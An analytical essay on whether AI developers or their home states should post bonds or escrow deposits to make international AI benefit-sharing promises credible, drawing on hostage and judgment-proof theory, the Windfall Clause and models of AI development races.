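# Binding AI Developers Rather Than States to Post Benefit-Sharing Collateral

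## What it means to bind a developer instead of a state

Benefit-sharing means passing on money, products, access or know-how from a technology to people or countries that do not own it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defines it for AI as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits.

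Many of the reasons for sharing AI benefits have to do with development and fairness, but another is bargaining. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, found that such agreements often offer states clear benefits so that they join or stay. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed AI treaties, suggests that a share of AI resources and technology could draw in states that are not at the forefront. In return, those states would accept limits on the AI they build or host.

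A benefit-sharing bargain rests on a promise, which governments make in most proposals. The companies that build the most capable AI models (the developers) could instead make the promise themselves and post something valuable as collateral.

### A promise due in five years

Suppose a group of poorer countries signs an agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They agree not to train such models and not to host the data centres where others could. In return they will get access to AI services worth $10 billion, due in five years. (The numbers are invented.)

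The poorer countries keep their side of the agreement for five years before the services fall due. In *Credible Commitments*, Oliver Williamson (1983) observed that credible commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. Five years of not building an AI industry is close to such an investment, because a country that leaves the agreement in year six cannot get back the engineers who emigrated.

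Whoever owes the services gains by delivering them late, because the same chips can serve paying customers in the meantime. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) used a discount rate of 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for an internet software firm, to price a pledge by AI companies. At that rate, delivering the $10 billion one year late saves about $0.9 billion in present value, and delivering it five years late saves about $3.8 billion, even if the full amount eventually arrives.

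Delay also reduces the recipients' leverage. Their only threat is to leave and start training their own models, and that threat weakens as they fall further behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that what the strongest powers want from an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next closest one. Countries much further back start with a wider gap.

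The phrase "worth $10 billion" also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen notes that a provider of AI access can offer models one to three generations behind its best, slow them down, filter their answers or cut the connection. Justen means these as safeguards against misuse, and they are sensible ones, but each is also a way to deliver less than the recipients thought they had bargained for. Justen adds that a benefit the giver can easily revoke, such as access to a model over the internet, needs more credibility behind it than cash, which is hard to take back.

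Poorer countries already voice this kind of doubt in negotiations over what drug makers and rich countries will owe in the next pandemic. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, says in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* that countries in the global south "want ironclad guarantees" that if they share a virus sample, they will get the resulting drugs and vaccines. They remember that rich countries bought the COVID-19 vaccines first, and several times over.

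### Who owes, and what stands behind the promise

The *obligor* is the party that owes the promised benefit, which in the example could be a government or a developer. The *recipient* is the country, fund or body promised the benefit, here the poorer countries or an institution acting for them. The *home state* is the state whose law governs a developer and can permit or block its exports. The obligor and home state are usually the same party when a government makes the promise, but a developer and its home state are two parties with separate interests.

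*Credibility* is the strength of the recipient's reasons, when it accepts the limits, to expect delivery later. Sincerity is only a small part of it, because a sincere government can lose an election before it delivers.

One reason to consider binding developers is that they hold the benefits to be shared. Justen, writing mainly about what the US government might offer, concedes in a footnote that the gains from advanced AI may keep going mostly to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, leaving the government with little more than extra tax revenue. Justen thinks it is too early to rule out a close partnership between the government and these companies. A government in that position that promised $10 billion of model access would still have to buy or requisition that access. Developing countries have also pressed for commitments from firms in the pandemic talks, where one of their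 key requests, according to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), was a fixed commitment from each participating manufacturer to share part of its production.

*Collateral*, the remaining term, is something of value that the obligor puts beyond its own control in advance and loses if it breaks the promise. People also use the word loosely for two weaker arrangements, so it helps to apply the example to all three.

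A developer could simply sign a contract to supply the $10 billion of services in year five. This is an *unsecured promise*. It may well be binding, and the recipients could sue to enforce it. But no asset secures it, so they would have to win in court and then compete with the developer's other creditors for whatever was left. The Windfall Clause, under which AI firms would commit early to donate part of any extremely large profits, is also an unsecured promise.

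The developer could instead reserve a share of its future output, such as a fifth of its computing capacity in year five. With this arrangement, called a *set-aside*, the recipients don't have to negotiate over what "$10 billion" will buy in five years, because they get a fifth of whatever capacity there is. But if the developer has no capacity by then, they get nothing. Under Article 12 of the 2025 Pandemic Agreement, drug makers would sign set-aside contracts with the World Health Organization (WHO), promising it part of their output in a pandemic.

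With collateral proper, the developer gives something up now. It might pay $2 billion into an account at a neutral bank, getting the money back when the services arrive and forfeiting it if they do not. Money that an obligor pledges this way, or a third party's guarantee to pay it, is a *bond*, and the arrangement with the bank is an *escrow*. In a version for states that Justen labels speculative, each party deposits something valuable with a neutral third party, gets it back by default, and loses it if it defects, possibly to its competitor.

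The set-aside is the arrangement most easily mistaken for collateral, because in both the developer has "reserved" something. They differ in who holds the asset when the developer breaks its promise. Under a set-aside, the developer still has the chips and the recipients have a claim to them, while under an escrow, the bank has the money.

### Three routes to a company

The easiest way to commit a company is a voluntary pledge, because the company announces what it will do and no outsider has to agree. O'Keefe and colleagues count this ease as an advantage of starting with firms, since their proposal requires convincing only individual companies, while a new tax requires a political majority. But a company can usually revise a bare announcement as easily as it made it, so O'Keefe and colleagues want a signatory's pledge to become a legal commitment that includes monitoring and enforcement.

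A developer can make its promise in a contract with an international body, which can then hold the developer to it. WHO, for instance, can sign agreements in its own name. But no company has to sign, so the body needs to get the signature while the company still wants something. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the nonprofit Third World Network, told the US public broadcaster NPR, in a story KBIA republished, that if WHO is chasing a company for a contract five years later, "they can just say no." In the AI example, the developer likewise needs to sign before the poorer countries accept their limits.

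The third route is a national law that carries out a treaty. It is indirect because a treaty binds only the parties that consent to it, and these can only be states or, sometimes, organisations that states have set up. The WHO (2025) Pandemic Agreement, for example, defines a "Party" as a state or a regional economic integration organisation, such as the European Union, so a vaccine maker could not join. The same holds for AI. Under Article VII of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that would limit the computing power used to train AI, each state party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute AI's benefits globally. The article gives no amount or date and does not mention developers. If the poorer countries in the example had accepted that wording, they would have been promised further talks instead of $10 billion.

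A treaty can therefore bind a company only if a state uses its power over that company. In some countries a treaty can take effect directly in domestic law if its terms are precise enough, while in others the legislature must first pass a statute. In both cases the company is subject to its own country's law and courts.

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, a 2011 advisory opinion by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), explains why. The convention's rules are treaty law and bind only those that have accepted them, while mining companies "find their legal basis in domestic law". Sponsorship closes this gap by obliging the state to use its power over the company.

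The chamber then held that a state's duty to "ensure" that a company complies is a duty of conduct, not of result. The state must do its utmost, with due diligence, but it does not guarantee compliance. Under the convention, a sponsoring state that has adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures is not liable for damage its company causes by failing to comply.

In the case of the $10 billion, suppose the home state signs a treaty, passes a good statute requiring its developer to provide the services, and enforces it in earnest, but the developer fails anyway. On the seabed model, the home state has done its duty, and the recipients are left to pursue the developer, quite possibly in the home state's courts. Negotiators of an AI treaty could instead make the state guarantee the full sum, but they would have to write that in, and a home state would probably resist it.

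### Willing, able, allowed

Whichever route the parties take, a recipient trying to judge the promise has three things to find out.

1. Will the obligor want to keep the promise when it falls due?
2. Will it be able to?
3. Will it be allowed to?

Collateral most directly affects whether the obligor wants to deliver. In year five the obligor compares the cost of delivering with the cost of not delivering, and a forfeited deposit adds to the second. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms would escape their pledges through contractual loopholes, strategic accounting or plain defiance. States can also break their pledges, and they are hard to sue abroad because sovereign immunity largely shields them and their property from other countries' courts. Justen fears that the leading AI nation may at some point become so strong that it can break nearly any commitment with little consequence. Treaties,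 sanctions and reputation would then no longer make its commitments credible, and Justen offers no solution.

An obligor's ability to keep its promise depends on what it has in year five. By then, a developer might have gone bankrupt or fallen so far behind its rivals that nobody wants its models. Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court orders. A rich government is much less likely to run out of money, but it may own no models or chips.

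Until June 2026, permission might have seemed a formality. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals worldwide. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and switched both models off for all customers to be sure it complied. Its older models remained available. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reported that the government had never taken such sweeping measures against foreign access to an American company's frontier models. It quoted Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the rival developer Cohere, calling the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who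 had hoped Washington would not use this leverage.

The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had by then pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. OpenAI, under pressure from the same administration, had limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved.

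A state that makes the promise itself hardly needs separate permission to deliver, because it grants its own export licences. If it blocks delivery, it has changed its mind, or its courts or legislature have forced the change. A developer needs its government's permission, so it can be willing and able to deliver and still have to stop. If the $10 billion had fallen due in the third week of June 2026 under a contract that specified Anthropic's newest models, the recipients would not have received those models, whatever collateral the company had posted. A contract for "AI services" in general could still have been fulfilled with the older models.

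## What the theory of bonds and hostages predicts

Collateral can change what an obligor loses by breaking its promise, but it cannot lift an export ban. Economists use the term *hostage* for an asset that someone puts at risk to make a promise believable, whether or not the other side has any use for it. Williamson gave the standard account in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and reworked it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

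### Williamson's hostage model

In the model, a buyer orders a part from a supplier before learning how much it needs the part. The supplier can make the part with general-purpose machines, which keep their value if the buyer cancels, or with special tooling, which is cheaper overall but worthless if the buyer cancels.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the part will turn out to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The tooling costs the supplier $12 per part in advance, and making the part costs another $20. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $40 to break even. At that price the buyer goes ahead 60% of the time, and a $20 margin on 60% of orders just covers the $12 of tooling.

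Now suppose the buyer agrees to pay the supplier $12 if it cancels. The supplier can then break even at a price of $32, because it earns a $12 margin if the buyer goes ahead and collects $12 if the buyer cancels. The buyer posts this hostage willingly because it gets a lower price. It now cancels only when the part is worth less to it than the $20 the part costs to make, whereas without the hostage it cancelled whenever the part was worth less than $40.

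In the AI bargain, the poorer countries are in the supplier's position. Their five years without an AI industry correspond to the supplier's investment in tooling, and whoever owes them the services can still cancel. With good enough collateral, they could accept the same limits for a smaller share of the benefits, much as the supplier accepts a lower price. Williamson's result holds in full only if the hostage is as large as the supplier's lost investment and the supplier values it at its full worth, which suggests that the collateral should be money.

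Money is risky collateral because the holder wants it too. Williamson warns that a supplier might provoke a cancellation, or invoke a technicality, to keep the deposit. Recipients of AI services could similarly try to keep the collateral by complaining that the models they got were a generation out of date, and they might win if the contract promised something as vague as "$10 billion of AI services." *Denying Temptation to Grab*, a study of contracts between governments and the firms that develop natural resources, observes that firms bid less when they fear expropriation, so a government also gains by removing its own temptation to expropriate. Developers will likewise post less collateral with recipients they expect to grab it.

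Posting something the holder has no use for can remove the temptation to keep it. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman imagines a buyer who pays a deposit on rice for delivery next month. The seller now has a reason to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer instead sends his eldest son to stay with the seller, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy, but the buyer still wants him back. In Williamson's version, a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer as a hostage the one the other side finds less attractive.

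That advice has limits. Williamson gives it for cases where the hostage only has to *screen* partners, separating the reliable from the unreliable. If the supplier also needs to recover its losses, the hostage must be something the supplier values. The holder may also have no reason to carry out the threat. Friedman tells how King Stephen of England, besieging a castle in the 12th century, took the son of its commander, John Marshal, as security for a promised surrender. John used the truce to bring in supplies and troops, and said he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated the boy's worth to his father and, with nothing to gain by killing him, let him live.

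A neutral escrow holder with fixed instructions avoids both problems, because it does not profit from a forfeit or need the resolve to carry one out. But someone still has to decide whether the obligor broke its promise.

### When keeping the promise pays

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) puts the same idea into a simpler game. One party decides whether to trust another, which then decides whether to honour that trust or abuse it for a larger gain. The first party foresees the abuse and refuses the deal, although both would be better off with an honest one. But if the second party can first post a hostage worth more to it than the gain from abuse, it will honour the deal and the first party can safely agree.

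In practice an obligor that breaks a promise also risks a lawsuit and its reputation. If C is the cost of performing, B the bond, p the chance of having to pay damages, D the damages and R the value of the lost reputation, the obligor keeps its promise when

C ≤ B + pD + R

Suppose that in year five, the developer must give up $10 billion from paying customers to serve the recipients. The recipients have a 30% chance of winning $10 billion in court and collecting it, so expected damages are $3 billion. The developer also expects to lose $2 billion of business from other customers who stop trusting it. Without a bond, it breaks the promise, because keeping it costs $10 billion and breaking it costs an expected $5 billion. A bond of at least $5 billion would cover the difference and lead the developer to deliver.

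Suppose a state that courts can hardly reach has only a 5% chance of paying damages. Expected damages then fall to $0.5 billion, and the state must post a bond of $7.5 billion. These figures are illustrative, and the size of the bond depends on the assumptions behind them.

| Assumption changed | Bond needed ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| None (developer, as above) | 5 |
| 5% chance of paying damages (state, as above) | 7.5 |
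| Developer certain to pay damages | 0 |
| Developer has spare chips, so delivery costs it only $4 billion | 0 |
| Developer loses no reputation | 7 |
| Court subtracts the developer's forfeited bond from the damages | 7.1 |

In the last row, a court subtracts the bond from the damages. Each dollar of bond then reduces what the developer expects to pay in court by 30 cents, so its bond has to be larger. The state's bond rises only to $7.9 billion, because the state expected to pay almost nothing in court anyway. The developer's advantage over the state shrinks from $2.5 billion to about $0.75 billion.

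In the example, the state and the developer also have the same reputation to lose, which is generous to the developer. A state with many other treaties to protect might have $4.5 billion to lose, and then a $5 billion bond would be enough for it too. But a state so far ahead in AI that it no longer needs partners might have nothing to lose, and would need a $9.5 billion bond.

### Obligors that cannot pay

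So far the developer has had $10 billion that a court could take. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses parties whose assets are smaller than their liability. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they cannot lose more than they have. If the developer has only $4 billion of reachable assets in year five, the expected damages fall from $3 billion to $1.2 billion, and the bond it needs to post rises to $6.8 billion. If it also stops caring about its reputation, as a developer close to bankruptcy may, the bond rises to $8.8 billion.

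Larger damages in the contract would not deter a developer that cannot pay them. If the developer had the money and a 30% chance of having to pay, damages of $27 billion would deter it without a bond. But a developer with $4 billion can ignore anything above that amount. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that earlier writers treated insolvent defendants and defendants who escape liability as the same problem, and propose separating them. A bankrupt developer belongs in the first group, and an immune state is closer to the second. Larger damages could in principle deter the state, but with a 5% chance of paying, they would have to be $160 billion.

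Shavell considers remedies including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, and liability for third parties that have assets and can control the risky party. Insurance must be compulsory because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have paid. Recipients of AI benefits would likewise have to insist on a guarantee, since a financially shaky developer would not volunteer one.

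A guarantee can also weaken the developer's incentive to keep its promise. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that the law requires to carry $1 billion of insurance on a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less than it would with its own $200 million at risk. Similarly, if a bank guarantees the developer's $5 billion, the recipients are sure of their money, but the developer bears the loss only if the bank can recover the $5 billion from it, or can see it neglecting its promise and charge it more.

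Requiring the developer to put up its own money avoids this, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets. A $5 billion deposit would exclude small developers, including some that would have shared the benefits they promised.

Tying up capital costs even a rich developer money. At the 10% discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues used for the Windfall Clause, $5 billion returned after five years without interest is worth about $3.1 billion today. So posting the bond costs the developer about $1.9 billion even if it keeps its promise, or about $1.2 billion if the account pays 4% interest. Raub also counts legal fees, the loss of flexibility and the risk that the holder does not return the hostage. A party will post a hostage only if these burdens are small enough compared with what it gains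 from being trusted.

But posting collateral can reveal whether a party is reliable, if reliable parties lose less by posting it than unreliable ones do. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. An employee who expected a better offer elsewhere would be reluctant to buy, because being settled weakens his position in negotiating with another employer.

### When the home state forbids delivery

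Suppose there is a 20% chance that by year five the home state has banned the export, and that the developer forfeits its bond for any failure to deliver. A bond *deters* if the threat of losing it changes what someone does, and it *compensates* if the recipient gets the money. Under a ban the recipients collect $5 billion, half of what they were promised, so the bond partly compensates them. But it no longer deters anyone, because the developer that loses the money has no choice about delivering, and the government that imposed the ban loses nothing directly.

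The developer may even prefer the ban. Delivering costs it $10 billion, but if courts and customers excuse a company that obeys its own government, the ban costs it only the $5 billion bond. It then has little reason to fight the ban and some reason to ask for one. A clause that returned the bond if a ban were imposed would strengthen this incentive.

A $10 billion bond would remove the attraction and compensate the recipients in full. But if the developer had a one-in-five chance of forfeiting it through no fault of its own, posting it for five years would cost about $5 billion in today's money at the same 10% discount rate, compared with about $2.5 billion for the smaller bond. The developer would also have to pay for the services.

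Raub found the same tension in an extended version of the game, in which a mishap can ruin the deal even when the trusted party is honest. When mishaps are likely, the hostage has to be worth something to the party that trusted, because only compensation protects that party. But the hostage's value also has an upper limit, above which an honest party will not risk posting it. Without mishaps there is no such limit, since a party that means to perform expects to get the hostage back. Raub also notes that compensation has had a strong effect on trust in laboratory experiments.

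A ban differs from most mishaps because a government chooses it. To deter a government from imposing one, the agreement would have to put something of the government's own at stake.

### Deposits by states

In *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009), Gerber and Wichardt designed a deposit scheme for parties with no common authority above them. Their 2007 working paper, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, uses climate treaties as the main example.

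Each country first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If any country refuses, the institution refunds everyone, and each country then contributes whatever it likes. If all countries pay, each one gets its deposit back once it makes its agreed contribution, and otherwise forfeits it. Apart from a possible small fee, paying the deposit is safe, because a country risks it only if all the others have paid too.

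The deposit has to exceed the country's cost of contributing minus its own share of the resulting benefit. If cutting emissions costs a country $10 billion and saves it $4 billion in climate damage, the deposit must be more than $6 billion. The institution holding the deposits only has to resist demands for refunds, not collect fines, and Gerber and Wichardt suggest that the World Bank could do this.

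Gerber and Wichardt also describe some weaknesses. If several countries expect the others not to pay, none of them has a reason to pay, and the scheme never starts. Each country also needs enough money for the deposit and the contribution at the same time. They therefore propose splitting large targets into yearly steps, with the institution returning the deposits after each one.

The AI bargain is harder than the climate case in one respect, because a country that cuts its emissions gets some of the benefit itself. A home state that hands over $10 billion of AI services in year five gets almost nothing for it, since the recipients have already kept their side of the agreement for five years. Its deposit would have to cover nearly the whole cost of the services, less the value of any reputation it would lose by defaulting. If the services and the limits both came in yearly instalments, the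 home state would also risk losing next year's limits, so a smaller deposit might be enough.

The holder also has to be able to resist pressure from the depositor. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder, so the bank would be an awkward choice to hold an American deposit.

### Developers or states

The first argument for binding developers is that they are easier to sue, since they lack a state's sovereign immunity. But states do agree to arbitration and lose, and the harder part is collecting. *Swedish Supreme Court Weighs in on Immunity of Sovereign Wealth Fund Assets* (Fogdestam-Agius and Ahrel, 2022) explains that creditors can generally seize only property that the state uses for commercial purposes, which is hard to identify. Collecting from a developer can be hard too. If most of its assets are at home, the recipients will need its home courts to enforce the award,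 and those courts will probably accept an export ban as an excuse. Arbitration in a third country helps only to the extent that the developer has assets abroad.

A case against Kazakhstan shows how hard it can be to collect from a state. An arbitration panel in Stockholm awarded Moldovan investors more than $500 million. The investors then tried to seize property in Sweden belonging to the country's sovereign wealth fund, including shares in Swedish companies (Wuerth, 2023, *Central Bank Immunity Sanctions and Sovereign Wealth Funds*). The Swedish Supreme Court had to decide whether the central bank's management of the property made it immune.

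A state can waive this protection, however. The World Bank's *Legal Review* describes a UK statute that lets a state consent in writing to the seizure of its property in Britain, and a US statute that lets a foreign central bank expressly waive its immunity. An American court has held that the central bank's waiver must be clear and unambiguous, and that a general waiver by its government is not enough. If the money is already in escrow, collecting it may not require a court, as long as the holder follows its instructions.

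Governments can also reach a state's assets without a court. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they immobilised about €300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, as Janig recounts in *State immunity from non-judicial measures of constraint*. That weakens the premise that state property is out of reach, although perhaps not for the recipients in the example. A government can freeze only assets within its own jurisdiction, and a leading AI power is unlikely to keep many of its assets in poorer countries.

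States are more likely to survive than AI developers. The United States will almost certainly exist in five years, while a particular developer may have failed or merged with another. But a state that survives may become unwilling to pay. Rich countries met their pledge of $100 billion a year in climate finance two years late. And if a developer goes bankrupt, the recipients can still collect its $5 billion deposit, though they will get cash instead of AI services, and cash may not buy them access to the best models.

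Developers have the models and engineers needed for delivery, which favours binding them, but their home state can stop them, as it stopped Anthropic in June 2026. Binding the state instead deals with permission, but the state must then buy or requisition services from a company that may resist. A state willing to use its full legal powers could probably force delivery, whereas a developer has no comparable way to make its government lift a ban. This is the best reason to bind states, though the state most able to compel delivery also loses least by refusing.

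Developers and states both gain from delay. A developer mostly gains money, about $0.9 billion for a year's delay in the example, and the agreement can deduct at least that much from the bond for each year. If the developer forfeited the bond only on final refusal to deliver, it could postpone almost for free. A state also gains strategically as the recipients' leverage shrinks, and nobody can say how many dollars that is worth. The distinction is not sharp, since a developer racing its rivals may also value an extra year of computing capacity well above the market price.

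## The Windfall Clause: what a firm would owe and whether a court could make it pay

The Windfall Clause would bind AI developers themselves but would not require them to post a deposit. A developer that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever grew enormous relative to the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote it as a voluntary contract for private companies because private companies lead AI development, but their definition of a signatory also allows for a university or a nation.

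The other party to the contract is a *distributor*, which receives the money and spends it for the public good. In one version, expert managers make grants to the projects that do most for human welfare. In another, a trust holds the money in equal shares for everyone alive. A distributor could also fund teams that apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

Poorer countries that had accepted limits on their own AI would have no special claim to the windfall payments. The proposal leaves open whether states should get equal shares, whether population should count, and whether the poorest should come first. Countries bargaining over AI limits would have to get the agreement to name them as the recipients. They would also get a less certain promise than the $10 billion of AI services in the earlier example, which are due in year five whatever happens, because a windfall payment is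 due only if a signatory earns a windfall.

### What a firm would owe

The payment depends on a signatory's yearly profits before income tax as a share of gross world product (GWP), the world's total yearly economic output. Tying the payment to GWP keeps the threshold meaningful even if AI makes the whole economy much bigger. O'Keefe and colleagues offer an illustrative formula that works like income tax brackets.

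| Part of the firm's profits | Share of that part the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP. It would owe 1% of the next 0.9%, or 0.009% of GWP, and 20% of the remaining 1%, or 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, a little over a tenth of the firm's profits. Any firm in the third bracket would owe 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1) percent of GWP, where p is its profits as a percentage of GWP.

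With a GWP of $120 trillion (a round number, for illustration), the payments look like this:

| Yearly profits | Share of GWP | Payment | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | $0 | 0% |
| $150 billion | 0.125% | $0.3 billion | 0.2% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% |

In 2020 the Saudi state oil company Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits reached the second bracket. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of GWP in 2018 and would have needed to earn two-thirds more to reach it. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached the third bracket. The most profitable technology companies now earn well over $100 billion a year before tax, which puts them around the start of the second bracket. A signatory at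 that level would owe hundreds of millions of dollars at most, and the 1% rate is roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity.

After years of these small payments, a firm will find it harder to argue that it never meant to be bound, and the distributor will have had some practice while little was at stake. A firm could instead pay according to its market value, which is harder to understate than its profits, although it might then owe money in a year without profits. It could also cap what each investor earns, as OpenAI did at the time.

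### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars a year costs a firm little, because a windfall is unlikely and distant. In their example, which uses 2010 dollars, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. If the firm succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost of signing at $649 million. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug maker Gilead Sciences, gave away $447 million that year.

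O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost of signing at $649 million by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting. Dividing by 1.1 instead, the usual way to discount at 10%, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either sum. But the cost depends heavily on how likely the payments are and how soon they would fall due. If the same payments were only five years away and had a 10% chance of falling due, signing would cost about $330 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that firms will become less willing to sign as a windfall starts to look likely, and so they call the project time-sensitive.

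In return for signing, a firm might get goodwill from customers, an easier time hiring, and less hostility from governments. *The Windfall Clause* cites a study which found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. It also points out that a firm might not get to keep its windfall profits anyway. If AI had put many people out of work, governments would be under pressure to tax or expropriate the firm, and payments under the clause might partly replace what governments would have taken.

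A firm starts to earn goodwill when it signs, but only if people believe the promise, so at first it has a reason to want a strict, enforceable clause. Once it has the goodwill and the profits, it has an incentive to weaken the clause.

Directors owe duties to their shareholders, who might object to giving away profits under the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, where more major American companies incorporate than anywhere else. Its courts usually defer to directors' business judgement, and they allow gifts that bring a company something as vague as goodwill. They do expect a gift to be "reasonable", and use as a guide the federal tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this question, a court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum. The parties disagreed about whether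 the gift was worth 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%.

A firm earning 10% of GWP would owe a payment outside that range. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought in over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay from a company recently worth $100 million, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth. Shareholders would also have only about three years from signing to challenge the clause, so a later lawsuit would probably fail.

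I would be wrong to call this argument timeless, since it works only while a windfall looks remote.

 A developer whose own forecasts showed trillions in profits could not call the clause cheap, and a shareholder could use those forecasts in court.

### Two models of a race with a shared prize

Sharing a windfall might also make AI development safer, because a smaller prize leaves less reason to rush. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) builds on a model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a *capability*, the speed at which it could build transformative AI if it ignored safety, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone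 with nothing.

The model also includes *enmity* (e), a measure of how much firms mind losing. It ranges from 0, where a firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's safety level is s, the winner's payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

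Under a windfall clause, the winner gives away a share t of its prize. Let d be how much firms mind the money going to the distributor, on the same scale as enmity. The payoffs become:

- Winner: (1 − td) × s
- Each loser: [(1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d)] × s

If firms dislike the distributor's causes less than they dislike each other, losing now hurts less, and the leader can afford more caution. In effect, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − t)/(1 − td). Here is what that does to the race above if d is 0.2:

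| Clause | Chance of disaster | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Winner gives away 10% | 78% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Winner gives away 83% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Winner promises 83%, but firms expect only a 50% chance that it pays | 69% | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A pledge of 83% removes the risk of disaster and leaves even the winner far better off. But the illustrative brackets would take only about 10% from a firm earning 2% of GWP, which hardly changes anything. The safety result depends on a much more demanding clause than O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, and on firms believing the promise. If they give it a 50% chance, most of the benefit disappears.

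Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain from joining a clause, and that they accept causes they like less as the race gets more dangerous. In a moderately dangerous race between two firms, they would pledge the whole prize as long as d was no more than about 0.4. With more competitors, firms would sometimes join even if they would rather see a rival win than give their own winnings to the distributor.

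The paper also reports that firms usually have a stronger incentive to join once they know each other's capabilities than before anyone knows who is ahead. A firm that signed early would therefore rarely want to scrap the clause halfway through the race. The leader might want to weaken it, but would still prefer it to nothing. This finding is about whether firms would keep the clause during the race, and doesn't show that they would pay.

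However, a leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway would be better off without the clause. In the example, this applies to any leader with an advantage of 0.5 or more, which is also the firm most likely to win and owe the money. In the model, any one competitor could also block the clause by refusing to sign.

After the race, no one has an incentive to stay in the agreement. A winner that has avoided disaster gets a payoff of 1 if it keeps its prize and 0.83 if it pays what it promised. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might also gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings, but they leave that problem to whoever designs the clause.

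Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rival powers that are each deciding when to deploy an extremely capable AI system. If the system is safe, the first to deploy gets nearly all its value, V. If it is not, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The payoffs are:

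- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each side deploys once leading is worth more than following. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, because a side that waits still suffers if its rival goes ahead. The loss therefore cancels out, and the sides deploy as soon as V reaches I / [(1 − 2S)π], however bad the catastrophe would be.

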